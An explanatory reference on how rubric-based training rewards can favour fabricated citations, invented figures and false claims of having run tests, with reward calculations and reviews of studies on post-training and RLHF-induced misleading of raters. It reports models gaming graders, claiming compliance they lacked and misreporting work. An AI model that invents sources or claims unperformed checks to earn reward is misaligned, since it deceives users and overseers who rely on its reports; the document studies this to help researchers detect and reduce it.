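# Fabricated citations, data and verification claims under rubric-based rewards

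## What is a rubric reward, and what can its grader not check?

A rubric reward is a score that developers use to train language models on tasks with no single right answer. The rubric is a list of weighted criteria in ordinary language, such as "defines the term" or "cites a published trial". A second model, the grader, reads a response and marks each criterion as met or unmet. The weighted share of met criteria becomes the reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The grader usually reads only the response, so it cannot check whether a cited trial exists or a reported test ran, and an invented reference can receive the same credit as a real one.

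Rubrics are used to grade work that a program cannot check, such as medical advice and research reports. An older method works in mathematics and programming, where a program can compare an answer with a key or run a set of tests. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics as a training signal for medicine and science. Within a year, *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) described the approach as "increasingly becoming the default recipe" for open-ended tasks.

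### From criteria to a score

The model in training is called the policy. For each prompt it writes several responses, and each complete attempt, including any use of tools, is a rollout. Gunjal and colleagues drew 16 rollouts per prompt from a small open model and had GPT-4o-mini grade them. For a response *y* to a prompt *x*, the reward is

$$R(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,g_i(x,y)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i}$$

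where *k* is the number of criteria, *w* is a criterion's weight, and *g* is 1 if the grader marks the criterion as met and 0 if it does not. Note that *g* records the grader's verdict. Whether the verdict is true does not enter the formula.

One short answer to the question "Does evening coffee affect sleep?" is "Yes. Caffeine can delay sleep because it blocks adenosine, a chemical that makes people drowsy. Have your last cup at lunchtime." An illustrative four-item rubric would score it as follows.

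| Criterion | Weight | Mark | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that caffeine can delay sleep | 4 | Met | 4 |
| Cites a published trial | 3 | Unmet | 0 |
| Explains the mechanism | 2 | Met | 2 |
| Suggests a cut-off time | 1 | Met | 1 |

The reward is 7 out of 10, or 0.7. Adding a sentence that names a trial with its authors and year would raise it to 1.0.

The usual training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt. If four rollouts score 0.4, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.0, their average is 0.7. The update makes the best rollout more likely and the worst less likely, and leaves the middle two roughly unchanged. Rezaei and colleagues point out that a single number applies to every token (word or word fragment) in the response and carries little information about which passage earned it. If the top rollout scored highest because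 it named a trial, the update strengthens the habit of naming trials, whether or not anyone ran that trial.

Real rubrics tend to be longer and more specific. One question in Gunjal and colleagues' medical set is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. Its rubric has seven items. The two with the highest weight, 5, are for giving the correct dosing formula and recommending about 150 milliequivalents. A "pitfall" item with weight −1 covers failure to mention the danger of correcting the acidosis too fast.

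Developers score such negative items in different ways. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) add credit when a response avoids the fault. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives a formula that subtracts points when the fault appears and divides by the positive weights alone. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results without summing item scores, by having the grader read the whole rubric and give one overall rating from 1 to 10. The grader has the same information under all of these methods.

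### What the grader reads

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai et al., 2026) includes the prompt used to grade its deep research agent, a model that searches over many steps and writes a long report with citations. The prompt has slots for the question, the response and one criterion, but none for the documents that the agent retrieved, although a separate citation reward does use them. It tells the grader to judge only the aspect that the criterion names and to give a score from 0 to 2, which the training code halves.

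Mahmoud and colleagues print a longer prompt, but it gives the grader no more evidence. It contains the user's prompt, the response and the full list of criteria. The grader must give an explanation and a true-or-false verdict for each criterion, and may pass a compound criterion only if every part holds. The grader gets no search tool, source documents or log of work.

Some of these limits are deliberate. Gunjal and colleagues require that a person or a model be able to assess each rubric item alone, without outside context or specialist knowledge. Cost is another reason. Rezaei and colleagues count 80 grading calls per prompt (16 rollouts in each of five passes through the data), or about a million for a medical set of 12,519 prompts. A grader that also opened every reference would cost much more.

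A better grader does not solve the problem by itself. Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidate graders with the majority vote of three frontier models on medical criteria. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 82.9% of verdicts, and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B on 92.1%. But the panel members received the same message as the graders under test. High agreement therefore indicates that a grader reads the response carefully, but it is little evidence of whether the references in the response exist. A grader may recognise a famous trial or flag an implausible one using knowledge from its training, but that knowledge does not help with a real but obscure paper, which can look just like an invented one.

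### What it takes to settle a criterion

A grader can check some criteria from the text of the response alone. Checking others requires facts about the outside world, and checking still others requires a record of the work the model did. The table gives an invented example of each kind for three common tasks.

| Task | Text alone | Outside world | Record of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market report | Defines "market share" | Gives the market's size, with a source | Compared figures from three databases |
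| Medical answer | Says when to see a doctor | Cites a published trial | Checked the dose against the current guideline |
| Coding task | Explains what the function returns | Names the library version that fixes the bug | Tested the edge cases |

Suppose the market report puts annual sales of home batteries at $4.2 billion and cites an industry survey. The grader can confirm that the sentence contains a figure and a source. Someone would have to look for the survey to learn whether it exists and contains that figure, and would need the search history to learn whether the model compared the figure with anything else.

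The medical answer has the same problem, with higher stakes. A sentence about a trial of 312 patients reads the same whether or not the trial took place. The grader also cannot verify the claim "I checked this dose against the current guideline", because a correct dose could come from the guideline, from memory or from a lucky guess.

In the coding task, the model's closing message might be "All edge cases pass, including empty input." A grader that sees only this message can confirm that the model reported a test, but not that the test ran and passed. To check that, the grader would need the tool trace, which is the recorded sequence of the agent's tool calls and their outputs. It would also need the library's release notes to check whether the bug fix arrived in the version that the message names.

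A grader that reads only text cannot verify criteria about the outside world or about work done. A grounded grader, which can consult retrieved documents, the tool trace or the files an agent leaves behind, could verify many of them.

Whether a grader can check a criterion can depend on its wording. One sample criterion that Shao and colleagues give to their rubric-writing model, titled "Edge Case Handling", rewards a response that anticipates and addresses possible exceptions, which a reader can judge from the page. If it instead required that the exceptions had been tested, the page would not be enough. Wording can also make a criterion easier to check. Whether 150 milliequivalents is a safe dose is a medical question, but the bicarbonate rubric's author has already answered it, so the grader only has to find the number in the text. This works only where the author knows the answer in advance.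 A criterion that asks for "a published trial" leaves the choice of trial to the policy, and the grader has nothing to compare it with. Shao and colleagues make a similar point about vague criteria, which a model can satisfy by mentioning a topic superficially or by hallucinating facts about it.

Mahmoud and colleagues had a model classify 12,956 rubric criteria from 500 prompts by what the grader must check. Criteria that reward a response for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, prohibitions carried 5.0%, and criteria that require the grader to verify correctness independently carried 3.6%. These classes do not match the three columns above. Many of the "containing" criteria are specific assertions, like the bicarbonate dose, that a grader can check by reading the response, so 90.2% is not the share open to fabrication. The figures do show that little of the reward depends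 on anyone establishing the truth.

Adding a rule against fabrication does not solve this problem. One rule in that collection prohibits fabricating eligibility criteria, but the grader would need to know the real criteria to apply it.

### Reward hacking, error and deceit

Reward hacking means scoring well on the training signal while doing worse at what its designers meant it to measure. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. Under its definition, two reward functions are "hackable" if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. In the paper's example, the owner of a cleaning robot values three rooms equally but rewards the robot only for the attic. Cleaning the attic then scores 1 and cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0, although the second plan cleans more rooms.

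Later definitions of reward hacking differ on whether true quality has to fall. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, model a grader's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. They define hacking as training that increases the bias while true quality stalls or falls. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) requires the trained policy to end up worse, by the true measure, than the policy it started from. The medical policy in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* meets this stricter definition, at least as judged by another model. Training raised its rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on physician-written criteria held out from training fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

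Fabrication fits these definitions awkwardly. A policy might learn both to explain things better and to invent references. If its answers improved on balance, the invented references would not count as hacking under either Wang's definition or the one in *Correlated Proxies*. It is more useful to apply the idea of hacking to each criterion separately. The criterion "cites a published trial" exists to reward evidence, and a policy that invents the citation earns the criterion's weight without providing any evidence.

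*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks an "overclaim fraction", the share of criteria that the training grader marks as met and a stronger grader rejects. If the stronger grader also sees only the text, both graders will accept a well-made fake and the fraction will miss it. Mahmoud and colleagues trace hacking to two sources, graders that misread responses and rubrics that leave out something important. An invented trial can succeed without either, because even when the grader reads the sentence correctly and the rubric includes the right criteria, the grader lacks the evidence that would expose the invention.

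A model may garble a title or a year because it learned the facts badly, and it would do so under any training signal. Errors become reward hacking when training makes them more frequent because they earn a higher reward. A single bad reference is not enough to distinguish the two cases. That requires comparing, for instance, the same model before and after training, or two models trained on different rewards.

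Claiming that a model intended to deceive requires further evidence. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception by a language model as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) likewise reserves "lying" for questions to which the model knows the true answer. Reward hacking requires neither knowledge nor intent, because training can strengthen a habit of writing plausible references even if the model has no representation of whether they exist.

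*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "deception" more broadly, for any output that systematically induces false beliefs. It separates "behavioral" cases, which are side effects of training, from "strategic" ones. The strategic label requires evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading someone as a way to advance it, and selects its output on that basis. The paper classes hallucinated citations as behavioral. *AI Deception* (2025) discusses "bullshit", an indifference to how things really are, which may be the closest everyday description of a reference written to satisfy a criterion.

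Falsely reporting work is closer to deceit than inventing a reference. A model may have no information about whether an obscure paper exists, but an agent that reports a test it never ran has a record of its actions in its context that contradicts the report. That contradiction alone does not show that the agent meant to deceive.

### The kinds of fabrication

A *fabricated citation* is a reference to a work that does not exist. *CiteAudit* (2026) compares a citation's title, authors, identifier or web address, venue and year with authoritative records, and calls the citation a hallucination if no record matches all the essential fields. Formatting slips do not count. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) observes that a reader can still find the paper when "Smith" appears as "Smtih", but correcting a fabricated citation cannot help because the paper does not exist.

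People also cited non-existent sources before language models, as *GhostCite* (2026) acknowledges, but references follow rigid templates that models imitate easily. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes fabricated references that pair a real venue with a title it never published, combine real surnames from the field in a way that matches no paper, or give a title almost identical to a genuine one. A text-only grader can assess only whether each part looks right, and in these references each part does.

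A *misattributed citation* points to a real work that does not support the claim attached to it, so it passes any check that only confirms that the work exists. Shi and colleagues classify real citations used out of context as "pragmatic distortion", meaning statements that are technically true but misleading. All 50 deception benchmarks they surveyed test outright fabrication, but only three touch on distortion of any kind.

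An *invented figure* is a number presented as a finding with no measurement, calculation or source behind it. It is still invented if it happens to be close to the truth. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that required one exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, based on documents that contained no such number. A model-written rubric called for the answer "0.0%" on the grounds that there were no trials. A second model, instructed to maximise its score, gave that figure and received 100 out of 100, while an honest answer, which explained that the documents supported no estimate, received 36.

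A *false verification claim* is a statement that the model carried out a check, test or calculation when it did not. Such a claim is false even if the work itself is flawless. The final state (the files, databases and other contents of the environment when the agent stops) therefore may not settle whether a claim is true. Working code can show that a test would have passed, but only the tool trace shows whether the agent ran it.

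## Why can inventing evidence earn more reward than honesty?

Inventing sources earns more reward on average than honesty unless the grader catches enough of the inventions, because an honest response sometimes has no source to offer. A short calculation, done for this reference and covering a single criterion, gives the catch rate at which inventing and honesty earn the same average reward.

### The break-even detection rate

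Take the criterion "cites a published trial", with weight *w*. An honest response meets it with probability *q*, because the model sometimes knows or finds a suitable trial and sometimes does not. Its average earnings are *qw*. A response with an invented trial earns *w* if the grader misses the invention. The grader catches it with probability *d*, and the response then loses λ*w*, where λ sets the size of the penalty relative to the criterion. The average for inventing is

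$$(1-d)\,w-d\,\lambda w = w\,[\,1-d(1+\lambda)\,]$$

Fabrication pays when this is more than *qw*, which happens when

$$d<\frac{1-q}{1+\lambda}$$

Suppose *q* is 0.4. Without a penalty the threshold is 0.6, so the grader has to catch more than 60% of invented trials before honesty earns more. With λ = 2 the threshold falls to 0.2. (A student project discussed under "How far does checking that a source exists help?" also penalised fake references at double weight.) But a penalty works only if the grader applies it. When a text-only grader reads a well-made fake, *d* is close to zero, so the invented trial earns nearly the full *w*, compared with 0.4*w* for honesty, whatever the value of λ.

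The weight *w* cancels out of the inequality, so making the criterion more important increases the gain from inventing a trial but doesn't change the threshold.

The comparison so far is between a policy that never invents trials and one that always does, but a policy could also invent a trial only when it has no real one to cite. In those cases an honest answer earns nothing, and the threshold becomes 1/(1+λ), which is 1 without a penalty and about 0.33 with λ = 2. At λ = 2, a grader that catches a quarter of all fakes would therefore make constant fabrication earn less than honesty, but fabricating only when no real trial is available would still earn more.

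False alarms also help the fabricator. If the grader wrongly penalises a real citation with probability *f*, honest citing earns less, and the first threshold rises by *qf*. With *f* = 0.1 and λ = 2, the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.24.

Graders can fail to detect a false claim even when they could check it against the response itself. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, compared two trained models on a physics problem that asked for a derivation. The grader gave 1.000 to the first model's response, which claimed to contain the full derivation and meet the rubric, and 0.648 to the second's, which wrote out explicit formulas. When the researchers told the same grader not to give credit for claims of compliance alone, the first model's average score across the science test set fell from 0.830 to 0.404. That instruction helped because the grader could look for the missing formulas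 in the text, but it would not help the grader detect an invented trial.

### How group comparison enlarges a small gap

The inequality says which behaviour earns more. How strongly training responds to the difference depends on the algorithm. GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, expresses its comparison of rollouts as a number for each one, called the advantage. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the formula as

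$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ is the group's mean reward and σ its standard deviation. A rollout with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and one with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose four rollouts are equally good except that two invented a source and two offered none. The invented sources pass the citation criterion, which carries a quarter of the weight, so the scores are 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.75. The mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.125, which gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the criterion carried only 1% of the weight, the scores would be 1, 1, 0.99 and 0.99, but the advantages would be the same, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap.

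Bay and Yearick's results for right-or-wrong marks also hold for any group with only two different scores. The table applies them to groups of four in which the graders miss all the invented evidence.

| Rollouts that invent a source | Advantage of each inventing rollout | Advantage of each honest rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | no signal | 0 |
| 1 of 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 of 4 | +1 | −1 |
| 3 of 4 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
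| 4 of 4 | 0 | no signal |

Invented evidence is reinforced most strongly when only one rollout in a group contains it. In a group of 16, that rollout would have an advantage of about +3.9.

Once every rollout for a prompt fabricates, all the scores are equal and every advantage is zero, so training on that prompt neither strengthens nor weakens the habit. If one rollout in four were then honest, its advantage would be −1.73, and training would discourage honesty. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, samples extra groups and discards those whose scores are all equal, but this provides no training signal for a prompt on which every rollout fabricates.

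In real groups, rollouts differ on many criteria at once. If two rollouts invent a source as before, but one response of each kind is much weaker in other respects, the inventing pair might score 1 and 0.5 and the honest pair 0.75 and 0.25. The average advantage is then about +0.45 for inventing and −0.45 for honesty, less than half the earlier figures. Training even makes the weaker inventing rollout less likely. Over many prompts, the other differences tend to average out, but the steady advantage of having a source remains.

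Other papers describe the same amplification. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, describes a group in which one list matches an item that only one of 40 respondents named. After scaling, that match gets the same advantage as a match on an item that all 40 named. The paper treats this as a worst case, not a typical outcome. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that dropping the division improved results when rewards were dense and noisy.

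Dr. GRPO, another variant, does drop it. The advantages in the first example would then be ±0.125, and a criterion with 1% of the weight would produce advantages of only ±0.005. But the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that prompts on which only a few attempts succeed also count for less, and those can be valuable.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also weaken a penalty. In a group with λ = 2, for example, two rollouts might invent a source while two honestly offer none. If the grader misses both inventions, the two inventing rollouts have an average advantage of +1. If it catches one, their average is only −0.23, because the large penalty inflates the standard deviation. Across all the cases for this group, fabrication has a positive expected advantage until the grader catches about 44% of fakes, compared with the 33% that the simple inequality gives.

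### Why tests without credit for "I don't know" reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a statistical explanation for false answers of every kind. It begins with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the explanation predicts that the pretrained model will get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong. The same probably applies to the details of obscure publications. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, each gave a different wrong title.

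Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage this. Under the usual scoring, a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than an admission of ignorance. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday earns about 1/365 of a point on average. Kalai and colleagues prove that under such scoring, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model's beliefs about the answer.

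They also examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10 against a rubric. The rubric's wording suggests that "I don't know" could score below a fair answer containing invented facts.

A later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, used 4,326 factual questions to test how scoring changes the results of a simple method for reducing false answers. Each of four models answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. This lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61, but raised its score from 0.43 to 0.52 when the scoring subtracted a point for each error. The other three models showed the same pattern, so a developer who chose by accuracy alone would reject a method that reduced false answers.

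Rubric rewards can make the problem worse. A quiz grader has an answer key, so a guess earns credit only if it is right. A text-only grader has no key for "cites a published trial", so an invented trial earns credit with probability 1 − *d*, no matter how unlikely the trial is to exist.

A rubric reward also shapes a model more directly than benchmark scores do, because it changes the model's parameters at each training step. Benchmark scores act through developers' choices about data and methods.

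Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, points out that the statistical account includes both missing knowledge and the incentive to guess as causes but does not separate them empirically. The account explains why the incentive exists, but not how much of the fabrication in real models comes from it.

### Credit for saying "I found no source"

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how a test scores errors. The test would instruct the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*, because a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points and "I don't know" scores 0. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. The later paper shows that penalizing errors by *L* points creates the same incentive as giving *L*/(1 + *L*) points for abstaining.

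The same idea extends the calculation for citations. Let a response that says "I found no source" earn a share *a* of the criterion's weight. An honest policy now earns *w* when it has a source and *aw* when it does not, and constant fabrication pays only when

$$d<\frac{(1-q)(1-a)}{1+\lambda}$$

When fabrication is a fallback, the threshold is (1 − *a*)/(1 + λ). The table gives the detection rates below which fabrication earns more reward than honesty when *q* = 0.4.

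| Policy and credit for admitting no source | No penalty | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always invents, no credit | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Always invents, half credit | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Invents as a fallback, no credit | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Invents as a fallback, half credit | 0.50 | 0.17 |

Giving half credit for an admission halves every threshold. The equivalence in the later paper implies that two-thirds credit with no penalty would have the same effect as a penalty of λ = 2 with no credit. Neither credit nor a penalty works if the grader never catches a fake, because the invented source still earns *w* and the admission earns less.

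Credit for admissions lets a model collect *aw* without searching, because a text-only grader cannot tell whether a model that writes "I found no source" actually looked. With *q* = 0.4 and half credit, a real search is worth only 0.2*w* more than an immediate admission, and at 90% credit the difference is 0.04*w*. Early in training, when searches rarely succeed, the difference can be close to zero. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found in *To Answer or to Abstain* that a fixed credit of just 0.05 led a search agent trained from scratch to refuse 99.9% of questions.

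Stating the rule in the prompt may not be enough either. In the later paper's tests, four models were told in the prompt how much credit they would earn for abstaining. When that credit was equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four answered so many questions wrongly that they would have scored higher by always abstaining. However, these models had only read the rule, not trained under it.

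### What the inequality leaves out

A policy has to produce a fabrication before training can reinforce it. If 1% of rollouts contain an invented source, about 15% of groups of 16 rollouts will include at least one such rollout. If the rate is one in 100,000, almost no groups will.

Wang, Hao and colleagues studied how long a model takes to discover a rewarded shortcut by adding a bonus for a known one, such as self-praise or particular words, to an otherwise ordinary rubric reward. The model learned to exploit the shortcut in six of eight settings, after 68 to 478 training steps. It never did in the other two, which the researchers attribute to the rarity of the behaviour in those tasks. The model learned shortcuts sooner when they already tended to appear in good answers. Models may also learn to invent references quickly, since thorough answers often cite sources, but the experiment did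 not test this.

The starting model also matters. In *OPD Before RL*, the model that learned to claim compliance had first imitated answers from a teacher that saw the rubric and was told to maximise its score. By step 600 of the later rubric training, a keyword search flagged such claims in 75.2% of its responses. The rate was 1.7% for a model prepared by having the teacher guide the student's own attempts token by token. The researchers suggest that the first model picked up the claims by imitation and that the reward then reinforced them.

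The inequality also assumes that the policy can tell a real source from an invented one, since it treats honesty and fabrication as separate options. A policy needs some ability to tell them apart if it is to fabricate only as a fallback. Without that ability, it may just learn to cite more often. If the grader cannot tell the difference either, real and invented references earn the same reward, and the mix depends on which the model produces more readily. As with reward hacking in general, neither case requires an intent to deceive, and Naboulsi does not claim that models fabricate strategically.

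Other criteria can discourage fabrication or encourage it. An invented trial might contradict a fact that the rubric lists, or add length to a response that faces a length penalty. But it can also satisfy both "cites a source" and "gives quantitative evidence". The deterrent may be weak in practice. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with a strong grader, it improved mainly on completeness and on criteria that reward the presence of content, while judges working without the rubric rated its factual correctness lower than before training.

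Finally, *d* can change during training. Training discourages the fabrications that the grader catches and reinforces those it misses, so the remaining ones may be harder to detect. A detection rate measured on the model's early responses could therefore overstate the later rate.

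## Does post-training cause models to invent citations?

Post-trained models invent citations far more often than base models do, but the evidence does not yet show that reward is the cause. A base model has only learned to predict text. Post-training turns it into an assistant, first by having it imitate example answers and later by favouring some of its answers over others. Naboulsi compared models before, during and after post-training. This comparison can show when fabrication rises, but it cannot isolate the effect of reward because the study did not change any model's training.

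### How the study measured fabrication

The study used 900 questions, 100 for each combination of three domains (US federal case law, academic research and medicine) and three levels of difficulty. A third of the questions were about well-known works, a third about obscure ones (usually with 2 to 49 citations), and a third about works that do not exist. For the last group, Naboulsi searched four databases for similar titles and rejected any candidate too close to a real work.

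Twelve checkpoints, or saved versions of a model, answered every question. They came from three model families (Tülu 3 at two sizes, and OLMo 2), with four stages in each:

- the base model
- supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers
- direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it to favour the preferred answer in a pair
- the finished release, which in the Tülu families also involved reinforcement learning.

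Each checkpoint answered each question under four prompts. The first gave only the question, the second asked for at least two academic citations, the third told the model that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation, and the fourth asked, without mentioning sources, for at least three substantial paragraphs. The 43,200 responses contained 40,840 citations.

Software looked up each citation in scholarly and legal databases, and a language model with web search rechecked those the databases had not confirmed. A response counted as fabricated if at least one of its citations was fake, and as honest if all its citations were real or it cited nothing. Naboulsi publicly registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before querying any model.

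### What happened when the prompt asked for citations

Asking for citations raised the share of responses with a fabricated citation from 34.2% to 73.7% in post-trained checkpoints but lowered it from 9.0% to 0.8% in base checkpoints. These figures are estimates from a statistical model that weights each type of question equally. The raw percentages also rose in post-trained checkpoints, from 39.5% to 68.9%, and fell in base checkpoints, from 15.8% to 2.5%.

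The rate is low in base models because they rarely cite anything. The OLMo 2 base model cited a source in 5.3% of its responses, compared with 76.3% for the finished release. When the prompt asked for citations, the base models mostly stopped citing, and the study counts a response without citations as honest.

Asking for citations might also raise fabrication just by producing longer answers, which have more room for references. The prompt that asked for several paragraphs tests this. Post-trained checkpoints fabricated in 45.5% of their responses to it, about 28 percentage points less than when the prompt asked for citations, so length explains only part of the rise. However, in an earlier pilot with one commercial model, Naboulsi found that asking for length raised fabrication more than asking for citations did, so the result may not apply to every kind of model.

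A response is also more likely to count as fabricated if it contains more citations. If each citation had an independent 30% chance of being fake, a response with one citation would count as fabricated 30% of the time, and a response with two would count 51% of the time. Across all checkpoints, asking for citations raised the average from 0.87 to 1.48 per response, so some of the increase in fabrication comes from models citing more, even if each citation is as reliable as before.

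### Smaller effects under the original plan, and a refit on fifteen checkpoints

The registered plan accepted every citation that the databases confirmed. When Naboulsi checked 20 such citations by hand, 8 were fabricated. The study then re-examined 6,852 of the confirmed citations and reported results with and without the correction.

The plan had also listed 23 checkpoints, but only twelve ran. After seeing the first results, Naboulsi added three more from the list: the finished release of Llama 3.1 70B, and the base and finished versions of Qwen2.5 72B. The table shows the percentage-point effect of asking for citations under each version of the analysis. The last column compares the request for citations with the request for length, in post-trained checkpoints only.

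| Analysis | Change in base models | Change in post-trained models | Difference between the changes | Citation prompt minus length prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 checkpoints, corrected | −8.3 | +39.5 | 47.8 | 28.4 |
| 12 checkpoints, as registered | −8.0 | +25.5 | 33.5 | 12.6 |
| 15 checkpoints, corrected | −1.8 | +39.8 | 41.5 | 28.1 |
| 15 checkpoints, as registered | −2.4 | +26.5 | 28.9 | 13.2 |

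The rise in post-trained models appears in every version, though it is about a third smaller without the correction. The fall in base models is less certain. Three of the four base models fabricated less when the prompt asked for citations, but the Qwen2.5 base model's fabrication rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7%, much like a post-trained model's, and Naboulsi does not know why.

The refit also gives a sense of how much the number of citations contributes to the main result. Adjusting for that number lowered the odds ratio from 6.75 to 2.28, where 1 would mean that the request affected base and post-trained models equally. The adjustment cannot cleanly separate citing more from citing worse, because the request itself changes how many citations a model gives.

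### When fabrication rose, and on which questions

Most of the increase came early in post-training. Compared with the base model, the odds of a fabricated citation were about 10 times higher after SFT and 17 times higher after DPO, with almost no change after the final stage. SFT uses no reward score, so reward cannot directly explain the largest step. Reward could have contributed indirectly if the example answers came from models that had already learned to produce answers a grader scores highly, but the study did not examine where those answers came from.

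Naboulsi had predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most on obscure works, where a real source exists but the model is unlikely to remember it. The break-even calculation gives a similar reason to expect this, since a model gets less reward for honesty when real sources are hard to find.

The fabrication rate on obscure questions rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in finished ones, but contrary to the prediction, it rose about as steeply on well-known works. The first analysis had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size, so its null result was weak evidence against the prediction. The refit raised that chance to 83%, or 69% under the stricter threshold the study used to allow for multiple tests. It again found no concentration on obscure works, and the estimated rise was slightly steeper on well-known ones.

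Fabrication rose more slowly on questions about nonexistent works than on questions about well-known ones. This may be because the rate for nonexistent works was already high in base models and had less room to grow, but the study did not test that explanation.

### How far to trust the rates

The comparisons are more reliable than the percentages. Naboulsi tested the automatic checks on 150 hand-labelled citations, a sample chosen to include many fakes. The checks caught 78% of the fabricated citations, and about a fifth of the citations they flagged as fabricated were real. Naboulsi labelled the whole sample alone, so we don't know whether a second person would have agreed with the labels.

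The checking model also changed partway through. It labeled 36.9% of the first 16,500 citations as fabricated but about half of the rest, although the mix of questions and models had barely changed. This would distort the main comparisons only if it affected some prompts or training stages more than others. One of the main tests for this found a difference, almost entirely under the prompt that welcomed uncertainty. The other main tests found none, but they could have missed a small one.

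The checks did not identify real works cited for claims they did not support, so the results cover fabricated citations but not misattributed ones. The tests used open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters and no search tools, so they do not show how often the leading commercial models fabricate citations.

### Reward, missing knowledge or instruction-following?

At least three explanations could account for fabricated citations, and more than one could be true.

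| Explanation | What it predicts | What the study found |
|---|---|---|
| Reward: training favours answers that look well sourced | Fabrication rises with post-training, especially where real sources are hard to find | A large rise, but mostly during SFT and not concentrated on obscure works |
| Missing knowledge: the model cannot recall a source and produces a plausible substitute | Fabrication depends on how hard the source is to recall | A steep rise after post-training even on well-known works |
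| Instruction-following: the model does as asked, whether or not it has a source | Fabrication rises when the prompt asks for citations, mainly in models trained to follow instructions | This pattern, except in the Qwen2.5 base model |

Missing knowledge must be part of the cause, since a model that could recall a suitable source would not need to invent one. But it does not explain why the same question produces more fabrication when the prompt asks for citations, because the model's knowledge is the same under both prompts.

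Instruction-following fits the main result well. A model that post-training has taught to comply with requests will supply two citations when asked for two, even if it can recall only one. Consistent with this, the prompt that welcomed uncertainty cut the share of responses with any citation from 67.7% to 31.9% across all checkpoints. Even the increase under the plain prompt could partly reflect compliance, because Naboulsi describes the questions themselves as asking for citations.

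Naboulsi offers indirect support for the reward explanation, using a small preference model that scored responses on four surface features: the number of citations, their formatting, and the plausibility of their authors and venues. It had no information about whether the cited works existed. After training on Tülu 3 responses, it scored the finished OLMo 2 model above its base version in 85.8% of 3,600 pairs. When both responses had the same number of citations, the figure fell to 51.6%, close to chance. An evaluator like this would favour the model that fabricates more because that model cites more, not because its fakes look convincing. But the preference model was only a stand-in, and the study does not show that any developer's reward worked this way.

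The failed prediction about obscure works is evidence against the idea that a model learns to invent sources only when it has no real ones. It is weaker evidence against the simpler idea that reward teaches the model to cite more on every kind of question.

In a further experiment, a simple classifier used the activations of the smaller Tülu 3 model to separate fabricated citations from real ones. It scored 0.886, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance on citations. The first result means the activations contain information related to fabrication, but it does not show that the model can identify fake references or that this information affects what it writes.

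The reward and instruction-following explanations also overlap. If a grader gives credit for obeying the instruction "cite two sources" but cannot check the sources, the reward teaches the model to comply by inventing them. Naboulsi acknowledges that separating the two explanations would require training the same model under different rewards.

### Earlier evidence from human raters

Before rubric rewards were introduced, researchers were already concerned that training might reward convincing errors. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually rewards a model for answers that people are likely to prefer. They typically gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether answers to reading-comprehension questions and programming problems were correct.

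After training, the models were better at convincing the raters but no better at the tasks. The rate at which raters accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% for the questions and 18.3% for the programs. Wen and colleagues called this "U-Sophistry", short for "unintended sophistry", because they had not set out to train models to mislead.

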